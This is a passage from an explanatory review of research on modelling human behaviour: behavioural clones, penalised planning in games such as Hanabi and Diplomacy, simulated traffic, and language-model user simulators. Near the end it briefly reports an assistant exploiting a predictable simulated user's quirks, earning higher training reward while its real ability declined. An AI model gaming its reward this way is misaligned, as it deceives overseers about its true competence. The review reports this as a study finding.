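In Counter Circuit, the trajectory diversity agent scored 53 points less than the maximum entropy agent when paired with the clones, but only 27 points less when paired with people. The gap would shrink in this way if people adapted to a weak partner, though the clones' poor play in this kitchen could also explain part of the change.

Adaptation also reduced the effect of hidden preferences. In a kitchen where tomatoes are far away, HSP scored about 278 points with a scripted cook who insisted on tomatoes, while every other agent scored below 25. With people who were trying to score highly, HSP did no better than Fictitious Co-Play, probably because people who see that the AI only cooks onion soup can switch to onions. HSP was still the only agent that correctly added tomatoes to a pot that already held some, so it was more useful to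 people who kept using tomatoes.

In the study of intentions, people adapted to what they thought the AI was doing, and this changed which agent ranked first. An agent that made its intentions easier to see gained an advantage that tests with the clone couldn't detect.

People get better at the game as well as at working with a particular partner. Liang and colleagues found that scores rose during a session, and about half of their participants said they were new to *Overcooked*. They randomised the order of the agents, so practice shouldn't have favoured any one of them, but practice still makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from learning about the partner. None of these studies isolates that effect, for instance by comparing a person's first minute with an agent to their tenth.

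A team's score does not measure how much work the person did to achieve it, so Liang and colleagues also asked participants to rate each agent. One person complained that the clone-trained agent "didn't see the onions on the counter that I had placed". In the harder kitchen, people scored lower with the version of GAMMA trained only on human games than with the clone-trained agent, but they rated that version more favourably.

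### Comparing the studies

| Study | With a clone as partner | With people |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | Clone-trained agent well ahead of self-play | Same order, smaller lead |
| Strouse and colleagues | Fictitious Co-Play first, then the clone-trained agent, then self-play | Same order |
| Liang and colleagues, Counter Circuit | Best GAMMA agent finishes no higher than the clone-trained agent | Best GAMMA agent scores 70% more |
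| Yu, Gao and colleagues, Counter Circuit | HSP level with the best alternative | HSP ahead by about 21 points |
| Yu, Kasumba and colleagues | Clone-trained agent ahead of the belief-aware agent | Belief-aware agent ahead |

In the first two studies, tests with clones correctly predicted the large differences between self-play agents and agents designed to cope with unfamiliar partners. The wrong predictions were in comparisons between stronger agents, where the advantage depended on something that people did and the clones didn't, such as using the middle counter or reading a partner's intentions.

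The studies agree less about whether a clone is a good training partner, and changing only the kitchen can change which agent does better. In Liang and colleagues' study, the maximum entropy agent beat the clone-trained agent by about 23 points in Counter Circuit but lost to it by about 21 in the harder kitchen. Strouse and colleagues averaged over the five original kitchens, most of which allow fewer strategies.

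Scores also depend on how researchers build an agent. Yu, Gao and colleagues trained their own version of the maximum entropy agent and tested it in Counter Circuit with the same clones that earlier researchers had used. It scored about 110, twice the best result published until then. Fictitious Co-Play averaged 123 points with people in Yu, Gao and colleagues' study but 26 in Liang and colleagues', although both nominally used the same kitchen. The training method can't explain a difference that large, so a comparison between two agents is only meaningful within one study.

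One difference between those two studies is the speed of the agents. Yu, Gao and colleagues slowed theirs to roughly the pace of a human player, because people in earlier trials disliked partners that were much faster and left them little to do. In a kitchen where one cook can do every job, an agent at full speed can earn many of the points by itself, so its score depends more on its own skill and less on how well it cooperates.

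The participants did not represent everyone who might work with an AI. Most were paid online workers. The volunteers in the study of hidden preferences were between 18 and 30, and more than nine in ten were new to *Overcooked*. Experienced players might use more elaborate strategies or be less patient with a partner that ignores them.

Participants also had little time to get to know their partners. In Strouse and colleagues' study, they played with each agent at most once in a given kitchen, for one minute. In the study of hidden preferences, people could explore each agent freely before playing six scored games with it, and HSP still kept its lead in Counter Circuit. It is unknown whether the other differences would last through weeks of working with the same agent, when people would have much longer to learn its habits.

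## Clones combined with planning or reinforcement learning

To correct a clone's mistakes without losing its human habits, researchers improve it with planning or reinforcement learning and penalise departures from the original clone. Dizdarević and colleagues did this for their Hanabi proxies. The corrected policy can serve as a model of people or as an agent that works with them, and a model of people usually needs the larger penalty.

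### Reward minus a penalty

For a single decision, let $\tau(a)$ be the clone's probability of taking action $a$, and let $Q(a)$ be the expected total reward after that action. The corrected policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the policy matches the clone and grows as the policy becomes less like it. $\lambda$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this difference. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, used this objective for planning and called their method piKL.

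The solution multiplies the clone's probability by the exponential of the scaled value:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_b \tau(b)\, e^{Q(b)/\lambda}$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, solve it for $Q(a)$ and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

$$\lambda \ln Z \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi^*(a)}$$

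The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second term is the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

If the clone gave every action the same probability, the corrected policy would be the noisily rational model with $\beta = 1/\lambda$. The corrected policy therefore works like that model, except that it starts from people's usual habits instead of random choice.

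In the earlier example, the cook's clone interacts with the pot 60 per cent of the time, stands still 30 per cent and steps left 10 per cent. Suppose the cook's partner is waiting to get past with a finished soup. A planner estimates that the team will score, on average, 10 more points if the cook interacts, 8 if the cook stands still and 12 if the cook steps left.

| | Interact | Stand still | Step left |
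|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Strong penalty ($\lambda = 20$) | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Middle penalty ($\lambda = 2$) | 61% | 11% | 28% |
| Weak penalty ($\lambda = 0.5$) | 10% | 0.1% | 90% |

With the middle penalty, the cook wastes fewer turns but still does what people usually do. With the weak penalty, the cook nearly always makes the best move, even though people rarely make it. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by ten.

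The penalty also limits how far the policy can move from the clone. Copying the clone exactly gives a penalty of zero, so the policy departs from it only when the extra reward at least equals the penalty. If the values of any two actions differ by at most $D$, the divergence is at most $D/\lambda$. Jacob and colleagues proved a similar limit for planning with several players. In the cook's case $D$ is 4, so the limit is 0.2 with the strong penalty and 8 with the weak one. The limit of 8 has no effect, because no policy can diverge from this clone by more than $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.3$.

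Some methods swap the two policies in the divergence. The swapped version penalizes a policy for leaving out actions the clone would take, whereas the version above mainly penalizes actions the clone wouldn't take. The two versions have different solutions, but Jacob and colleagues found the choice mattered little in their experiments.

### Strength and prediction in chess, Go and Diplomacy

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that letting their chess clone, Maia, search ahead made it worse at predicting people's moves. Jacob and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same networks but made the search follow the clone more closely. The program explored 50 continuations before each move, and a setting controlled how strongly the clone guided the search. They did the same for Go, with a clone of professional players.

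| Players predicted | Clone alone | Best setting with search | Weakest penalty tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1% | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4% | 52.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

The gains in accuracy are small, but search also made the clones much stronger. With some settings, the clones with search won more than 90 per cent of games against the plain clone and still predicted people's moves better than it did. With the weakest penalty, accuracy fell below the plain clone's, so the earlier result was probably due more to how the search was set up than to search itself.

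Adding search to the clone improved move prediction most for strong chess players, perhaps because they plan further ahead. If so, search supplies planning that people do and the clone had failed to learn. Jacob and colleagues measured playing strength only in games between programs.

They then turned to Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders and reveal them at the same time. Armies can support the moves of other players' armies, so a player who never cooperates is unlikely to win. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves. A common scoring rule squares each player's number of centres and divides it by the sum of all the players' squares, so seven equal players would each score about 14.3 per cent.

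The value of an order depends on what the other six players do at the same time. piKL therefore simulates the same turn many times. Each simulated player shifts towards orders that have worked well so far, with a penalty for departing from the clone.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the planner predicted orders in 226 human games about as well as the clone, and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone when playing against six copies of it. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the planner predicted human orders less well than the clone, but it beat planning without a penalty on both prediction and score. A small penalty therefore improved play even when human likeness wasn't the aim. Planning had improved on the clone's predictions in chess and Go, but it didn't clearly do so in Diplomacy.

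### Diplomacy games against people

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) uses this kind of planning to train an agent called Diplodocus by self-play. Each simulated player gets a random $\lambda$, so some stay close to the clone and others pursue points more aggressively. Diplodocus itself plays with a small $\lambda$ because it is meant to respond well to people, not to imitate them.

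The researchers held a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one of four agents. The people knew that one player was an AI but not which one. The table gives each agent's rank by Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, among the 43 participants with at least five games.

| Agent | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalty | 27% | 1 |
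| Diplodocus, weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
| Best response to a clone | 23% | 6 |
| Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 percentage points, and Bakhtin and colleagues caution that they don't prove Diplodocus is better than the best people, or show a clear difference between it and the best response to a clone. Diplodocus's lead over self-play without human data is much larger. Three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which all chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

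The agents differed more clearly in games between programs. Against a varied group of agents, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29 and 28 per cent, while the best response to a clone scored 18 per cent. An agent that started from a clone but then trained by self-play, with no penalty for departing from human play, scored 15 per cent and became worse at predicting human moves as it trained.

Cicero, another agent from Meta, plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in writing. It combines a language model with planning that is penalised for departing from a model of human play. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Meta's Diplomacy team, 2022) reports that over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 per cent of those who played more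 than one game. Its success also depended on its messages, so we can't tell from this result how much the penalty contributed.

### Hanabi with human partners

To stop a Hanabi agent from exploiting a clone's mistakes, Hu and colleagues used a penalty at three stages:

1. They cloned about 235,000 games from the website BoardGameArena. Copies of the clone then played 250,000 new games, using search with penalties of various strengths. The researchers trained a second network on these games, with the penalty strength as an input, so that it could represent players of different skill.
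2. They trained an agent as a best response to this second network, with a small penalty for departing from the original clone.
3. When the agent plays with people, it searches ahead, with a large penalty for departing from its trained policy. The search therefore overrules the policy mainly to prevent serious mistakes.

The original clone averaged 19.7 points when paired with a copy of itself. The second network averaged between 21.8 and 22.7, and scored higher when the penalty was weaker.

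In the first experiment with people, 56 volunteers of mixed ability each played with three partners in random order, without knowing who they were. The average scores were 17.18 with the new agent, 16.73 with an ordinary best response to the original clone, and 14.54 with a human expert. The difference between the two agents is far too small to be meaningful. Hu and colleagues conclude that their agent outperformed the experts, but that is uncertain given the standard errors of 1.28 and 1.47.

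The results also varied with skill. The 14 volunteers who called themselves experts averaged 23.14 points with a human expert, 19.29 with the new agent and 16.93 with the ordinary best response. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts share well-known conventions, and that few of them play on the website that supplied the training games. The penalty kept the agent's play close to that of the people in its data, which did not always match how its human partners played.

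In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents, for up to 20 games each. The new agent averaged 22.23 points over 113 games, and the ordinary best response averaged 21.21 over 111. Teams reached a perfect score in 32 per cent of games with the new agent and 23 per cent with the ordinary best response. Both differences favour the new agent, but neither is statistically significant ($p = 0.097$ and $p = 0.058$). Hu and colleagues did not test the three stages separately with people, so even if the advantage is real, it is unclear which stage produced it.

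### A building assistant in Minecraft

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, compared cloned, goal-based and combined models of people on a task where a person follows a transparent blueprint to build a house in a simplified version of *Minecraft*. An assistant helps but can't see the blueprint, so it has to work out the plan from what the person does.

The clones learned from only 18 building sessions by five people, who built alone in half the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the other half. The goal-based models learned to build by reinforcement learning. The combined models used piKL to plan with a clone as the starting point. The table compares the two goal-based models with the clone and the combined model that used all 18 sessions. The loss is for people building alone, and lower is better.

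| Model | Loss on people's actions | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-based, roughly noisily rational | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Goal-based, with planning | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with planning | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | 80% | 95% |

The clone predicted single actions best, but in ten minutes it built only about half as much as people did. Adding planning made its predictions slightly worse but brought its building pace close to that of people.

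A smaller test shows a similar conflict. Giving the clone the person's previous action as an input lowered its loss from 2.40 to 1.89, but the clone then built less in the first ten minutes. This resembles the copycat problem, although the difference was small.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the combined models did best overall, and those trained with the goal-based models did worst. The researchers then tested an assistant trained with one of the combined models with 16 people. Each person built the same house several times: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant cloned from a human helper, and with an expert human helper.

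People needed significantly fewer building actions with the new assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, against 1.7 for the cloned assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The study shows that training with a combined human model can produce a useful assistant. No participant played with an assistant trained with a plain clone, so the study doesn't show that people would have found one less useful. The two were compared only in simulation, where three of the eight evaluators were themselves combined models.

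### Scoring simulated traffic

Companies that develop self-driving cars need simulated traffic for testing. The simplest method replays recorded traffic, but a replayed driver won't slow down if the automated car stops somewhere new. Researchers therefore train models on recorded driving to control the surrounding traffic.

Waymo, the self-driving car company, set up a public competition for such models. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines realism as matching the full distribution of human behaviour. *UniMM* (2025) describes the usual set-up as 32 closed-loop runs per scene, each lasting eight seconds and starting from one second of recorded traffic.

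The score measures how probable the recorded future is according to the simulated ones. Suppose a recorded car was moving at about 10 metres per second after four seconds. If 8 of the 32 simulations put the car at about that speed, the estimated probability is 0.25. If only 2 do, it is about 0.06. A model therefore scores better when its simulations cover several plausible speeds than when all 32 produce the same wrong one. If people give way at a certain kind of junction half the time, the best-scoring model will have the car give way in about half its simulations.

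*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) lists three groups of measurements: how a vehicle moves (speeds and accelerations), how it interacts with other road users (distances, collisions and the time left before a possible collision), and its position on the road. A weighted average of these gives a score from 0 to 1. Even SUMO, a simulator with hand-written driving rules, did fairly well on the 2024 test, with a score of 0.653 (*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, 2025).

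This is a better test of a simulated driver than the distance between one predicted path and the recorded one. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023) reports that the model with the smallest path error in the first competition did not have the highest realism score. But the recordings contain only one outcome for each scene, so they can't show how people would have reacted if the automated car had done something different.

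Some researchers now train directly for realism. *RLFTSim* (2026) starts with a model trained to imitate recordings, then applies reinforcement learning in the simulator, using a version of the realism score as the reward. It reports more realistic traffic than imitation alone produces. Reinforcement learning gives the model practice in situations it creates itself. However, a high realism score is weaker evidence of realism once a model has been trained to raise it, because the training would not correct faults that the score misses.

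### Self-play with a little human driving

Self-play can produce simulated drivers that reach their destinations safely among copies of themselves but behave strangely around people. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, added a penalty for departing from human driving. The resulting drivers were more humanlike and coordinated better with replayed traffic. A slow simulator limited the study to 200 scenes, and training took five days. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) kept its simulated drivers close to a large model trained on about 500,000 scenes.

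In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) asked how much human data such a penalty needs. They trained small clones on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of driving. Each clone then served as the reference for a policy that practised in simulation for the equivalent of about 60 years. The policy gained 1 point for reaching the destination and lost 1 for a collision or leaving the road. They compared these policies with a leading model that first learned to imitate recordings, then trained further to keep its own simulated driving close to those recordings.

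| Policy | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without a penalty | None | 2.1% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with a penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.725 |
| Imitation with closed-loop training | 52 days | 1.6% | 0.755 |

The collision figures come from 10,000 new scenes with replayed traffic. The model that stayed closest to the recordings was the most realistic but not the safest. When a single policy controlled every vehicle, this model collided 6.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for the self-play policy anchored to 30 minutes of data. A researcher who wants a safe driver and one who wants realistic traffic could therefore choose different models.

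The penalty also made up for the reward's lack of a rule about driving at a normal speed. Like most reinforcement learning, the training valued early rewards more than late ones, so drivers trained without the penalty rushed. They reached their destinations in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for drivers trained with it. The penalty reduced the average error along the direction of travel, measured against the recorded cars, from 13.3 to 5.6 metres.

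With only 10 minutes of driving data, at-fault collisions fell to 1.4 per cent, but collisions of all kinds rose from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent. Using more than 30 minutes did not improve realism further, which Cornelisse and colleagues take as a sign that the quality of the clone was limiting the policy.

The demonstrations came only from the recording car in each scene, because its driving is usually the best. Thirty minutes of demonstrations covers about 200 scenes, so the anchor may have learned little about unusual drivers. On the 200 hardest scenes, the penalised policies had at-fault collisions 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of the time. These tests all used replayed or computer-controlled traffic, so they don't show how well the policies would drive around people who react to them.

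### Faults that the penalty preserves

Planning and reinforcement learning can correct faults in a clone that lower its reward, such as needlessly losing Hanabi games or building a house at half a person's speed. They don't correct faults that have no effect on the reward. The penalty for departing from the clone limits the drift away from human habits that occurs in self-play.

In the earlier loop-shaped kitchen, for example, a clone that sees only the current position chooses each direction half the time, although each person always goes in one direction. If both directions have the same value, the exponential terms cancel, so the corrected policy also chooses each direction half the time, whatever the value of $\lambda$, and changes direction as unrealistically as the clone. Using several values of $\lambda$, as Diplodocus does, gives simulated people different levels of skill but the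 same underlying habits, because they all share one clone.

Rare behaviour is also hard to recover. Suppose people sometimes give an unusual hint in Hanabi, but the clone gives it a probability of only 0.001, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary hint. For the corrected policy to choose both equally often, the unusual hint must be worth more by

$$\lambda \ln\frac{0.6}{0.001} \approx 6.4\,\lambda$$

The planner may estimate that a useful convention has no value. It calculates what a hint is worth by simulating the partner's response, and if the simulated partner is also based on the clone, it won't respond to the hint as the convention requires. The convention then appears useless as well as improbable. If the clone gives an action a probability of exactly zero, the planner will never choose it, however large the reward.

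The penalty is also least reliable in unfamiliar situations. Cornelisse and colleagues apply it in the situations the policy reaches during training, which is better than applying it only to recorded ones. But if people never reached those situations, the clone's predictions there are extrapolated from other situations, and the penalty pulls the policy towards them.

The reward can introduce new errors. Suppose people make tomato soup half the time because they like it, and the clone learns to do the same. If the reward makes onion soup worth 4 points more, a planner with $\lambda = 2$ will choose onion soup 88 per cent of the time, treating people's taste as a mistake. A larger penalty would preserve more of both their taste and their real mistakes, and a researcher who sees only actions and points may not be able to tell the two apart.

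Choosing $\lambda$ therefore requires evidence about people. Laidlaw and colleagues tried three penalty settings for their best combined model in *Minecraft* and compared its building speed with that of real players.

| Penalty | Loss on people's actions | Built after 3 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.28 | 39% | 82% | 92% |
| Middle | 1.98 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
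| Strong | 1.91 | 21% | 65% | 88% |
| People | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The strong penalty gave the best predictions, the middle one matched people's early progress, and the weak one came closest to their progress after 10 and 20 minutes. The researchers chose the middle setting as a compromise. In chess, the best setting for predicting players rated 1900 relied less on the clone than the best setting for players rated 1100. The best value of $\lambda$ may therefore differ between groups of people and between stages of a task.

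## Comparisons of simulated and real users of AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants also need people to practise on, but often use a model instead. A user simulator is a language model that writes the human side of a conversation with an assistant. Developers usually prompt a model already trained as an assistant to play the user, which requires no recordings of people. They can instead fine-tune a language model (train it further) on messages that real users wrote. Only this fine-tuning is behavioural cloning, so the faults of prompted simulators are not evidence against clones.

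### Words as actions

In a conversation, the situation is everything written so far, $h$, together with what the user wants, $z$. The action is the user's next message. A language model builds the message from tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the probability of a message $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ is

$$\pi(x_1, \ldots, x_n \mid h, z) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} p(x_j \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{j-1}, h, z)$$

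Training minimises the same cross-entropy loss $L$ as before, averaged over tokens. Researchers usually report $e^L$, called the perplexity. A perplexity of 7 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, cloned users from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They trained a model on about 344,000 conversations to predict the user's turns instead of the assistant's, and tested it on conversations from different users. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a general summary of what the user wanted. The model received this summary as input so that researchers could later give it a goal of their own. It also learned to produce a marker where the real user had stopped writing.

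The larger of their two models, UserLM-8b, had a perplexity of 7.4 on user messages from a separate collection, compared with 20.8 for the best of the other models they tested. The summaries may have helped, because GPT-4o wrote them after reading the whole conversation, including the user's later messages. But UserLM-8b also had a much lower perplexity without them, at 14.9 compared with 35.0.

Naous and colleagues then compared its behaviour with that of GPT-4o, which they had prompted to reveal information gradually, keep its messages short and make occasional typing errors.

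| Test (scores out of 100) | People | UserLM-8b | Prompted GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 94.0 | 94.6 | 74.4 |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal summary | 1.7 | 2.7 | 7.7 |
| Human-written, according to an AI-text detector | 90.2 | 80.2 | 3.3 |
| Stays in the role of a user | – | 94.0 | 38.9 |
| Stops when the real user stopped | – | 63.5 | 1.4 |

In the role test, the simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o, prompted to act as the user, offered an answer about three times in five. The prompt did not undo its training to be helpful.

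### How the simulated user changes the assistant's score

Naous and colleagues also had each simulator present 65 maths and programming tasks to GPT-4o, which acted as the assistant. GPT-4o scored 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o simulated the user and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did.

They regard the lower figure as more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks in the experiment, so there is no human result to compare it with. UserLM-8b conveyed just over three quarters of the task information, compared with about 85 per cent for prompted GPT-4o, and added far more demands of its own, such as a name for the function it wanted. Real users also add demands, but if a simulator never mentions a necessary requirement, the assistant can fail through no fault of its own.

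*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent changes flight bookings or handles shop orders and must follow company policy. A program checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, with three people per task, and ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. Twenty-seven of the simulators were general-purpose models prompted to play a customer, and the other four, including UserLM-8b, were fine-tuned to simulate users or behave in a humanlike way.

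The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the prompted simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode". Only 1 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's, and 49 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's. Prompted simulators tended to give the customer's name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might begin by asking for help with a return.

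The agent did worse with all four fine-tuned simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated role-playing instructions, rather than taking it as a sign of realism. UserLM-8b sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent, and it gave 4.8 identifying details per message, compared with 2.6 for people. On an index of overall resemblance to people, the best prompted simulator scored 76.0 and UserLM-8b scored 62.0, while different groups of participants scored 92.7 against one another.

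UserLM-8b did poorly, but this is a weak test of cloning because none of the four models was trained on recordings of customers doing these tasks. UserLM-8b was trained on people's chats with ChatGPT, and CoSER-8B, the best of the four, was trained to play literary characters. Zhou and colleagues deliberately kept their own human conversations out of training and suggest that fine-tuning on a separate collection is still worth trying.

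A humanlike style also does not guarantee a realistic level of difficulty. The researchers grouped the tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success with each simulator to its success with people. The average gap was 14.0 percentage points for UserLM-8b and 9.6 for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o's writing style was among the least humanlike. GPT-4o's gap was not much larger than the 8.1 points between groups of people.

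Participants' judgements of success also often differed from the result of the database check. They judged the task successful in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that failed the check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those that passed.

In *MIMESIS*, a study of a newer fine-tuned simulator, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) report a larger gap. An agent based on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 82 to 84 per cent of τ-bench tasks when three leading models were prompted to play the user, against 63.6 per cent with real users. However, Zhou and colleagues obtained the same 63.6 per cent with real users and an agent based on the older GPT-5.2. If the figure in *MIMESIS* comes from Zhou and colleagues' participants, part of the gap may reflect a better agent rather than easier simulated users.

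### Training an assistant with a cloned user

A simulator can also serve as a training partner. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and varied only the simulated user. All the main simulators came from the same model, with 14 billion parameters:

- a role-player prompted to act as a user with a given goal
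- a role-player whose conversations began with a real user's first message
- a role-player with a randomly chosen persona, such as an impatient user
- a clone fine-tuned on the users' messages in WildChat

Conversations lasted up to five turns on each side. Two other language models then scored how well the assistant had served the user's goal, which the assistant couldn't see.

Suh and colleagues first tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations for which the assistant writes the next reply. Different judges checked each reply against a list of requirements. The untrained assistant met 51.1 per cent of them. Training raised this to 53.6 per cent with the plain role-player, 57.7 per cent with the persona version and 61.5 per cent with the clone. A larger clone, with 32 billion parameters, raised it to 64.8 per cent, but a larger role-player brought no significant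 gain. This fits the idea that a larger clone learns more about how people write, while a larger assistant model mostly becomes a better assistant.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person saw replies from two anonymous assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued the conversation from there, for at least five turns.

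| Comparison | Share preferring the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clone-trained over untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Clone-trained over role-player-trained | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Role-player-trained over untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

Training with the role-player made no detectable difference to people. One participant found the clone-trained assistant "more personal and natural" and the other "generic and repetitive". People who wanted something brief sometimes preferred the untrained assistant.

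This is some of the most direct evidence that a clone can be a better training partner than a prompted model, but the human study used tasks that favoured the clone. On WildBench, the clone's advantage over the plain role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points, and not significant in maths or programming. The human study also left out the assistant trained with personas, which had come closer to the clone-trained assistant on WildBench than the one trained with the plain role-player. The side-by-side format may have reduced the differences, since both assistants continued from whichever reply the person had preferred.

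### Testing with unfamiliar simulators

Suh and colleagues also paired every assistant with simulators it had not trained with. One was a second clone, trained on later WildChat conversations with other assistants. The scores in the table run from 0 to 100. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to please than others.

| Simulated user in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-player | Trained with personas | Trained with clone |
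|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-player with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| First clone | 60.9 | 72.9 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second clone | 61.1 | 73.0 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

In tests with the plain role-player, the first and last training methods looked equally good. In tests with either clone, however, the clone-trained assistant was nearly ten points ahead, and people also preferred it. The gap widened over longer conversations with a clone, as errors do when a policy encounters situations outside its training. Suh and colleagues suggest that testing assistants with simulators they weren't trained with could be a practical substitute for some human studies.

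Simulated users are only partly accurate substitutes for people. The role-player-trained assistant scored far above the untrained one with all four simulated users, by 12 points even with the clones, whereas people had no preference between the two. The same judges scored these conversations and supplied the training reward, so training may have fitted the assistants to the judges as well as to the users. The human study also covered a narrower set of tasks.

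An assistant can learn to exploit a simulated user. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained two agents with the same off-the-shelf model as the user, but the model's wording was almost predictable for one agent and more varied for the other. The agent with the predictable user earned higher rewards in training, but the paper reports that its real ability at the tasks declined as it adapted to that user's quirks. More varied users reduced the problem.

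That simulator was not a clone, so the result doesn't show how easily assistants exploit clones. Suh and colleagues' clone-trained assistant scored best with every simulator in their test, which is evidence that it had not merely learned the weaknesses of the simulator it trained with. They still warn that a simulator has to remain realistic as the assistant changes during training. A clone trained on people's conversations with GPT-4 may have few relevant examples to draw on once the assistant behaves quite differently.

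*Controllable User Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and real users of an assistant kept out of training. Real users went back and refined their requests at a rate of 31.7 per cent. The rate was only 12.5 per cent for a simulator that ignored which assistant it was talking to and didn't update its state during the conversation, but 31.2 per cent for a version that took account of the assistant and updated its state. The simulator needed to model how people respond to a particular kind of partner, which an ordinary clone's inputs may leave out.

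### Losing track of the goal

A simulated user has more chances to leave out part of a task when the task is longer. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, measured this by splitting each user's goal into one to seven pieces of information. They counted a simulated conversation as valid if it conveyed at least 80 per cent of the pieces, ended on its own, avoided basic faults such as copying out the goal, and was classified as human by at least one of three automatic detectors.

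| User | Valid with 1 piece | Valid with 3 | Valid with 5 | Valid with 7 | Information conveyed with 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted | 35% | 5% | 1% | 0% | 68% |
| UserLM-8b | 50% | 10% | 5% | 0% | 47% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 85% | 24% | 11% | 3% | 59% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 91% | 50% | 37% | 13% | 79% |
| Real conversations | 88% | 76% | 82% | 82% | 99% |

GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI assistant model, failed mostly because it didn't sound like a person. UserLM-8b sounded more natural, but in the longest tasks it left out half of what it was supposed to convey. Nearly a third of its messages contained nothing relevant to the goal, compared with 7 per cent of people's.

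Such drift also has causes other than cloning. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows*, Teja, Talur and colleagues (2026) tested users simulated by language models on 500 tasks with several dependent steps and found that most failures came from drifting from the goal. Prompting the simulator to track its progress raised the success rate of mid-sized and large models by more than 12 percentage points.

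Gul and colleagues' remedy, UserLM-2.0, starts from a clone and continues with reinforcement learning over whole conversations. Its reward is

$$r = q\,(c + n + e)$$

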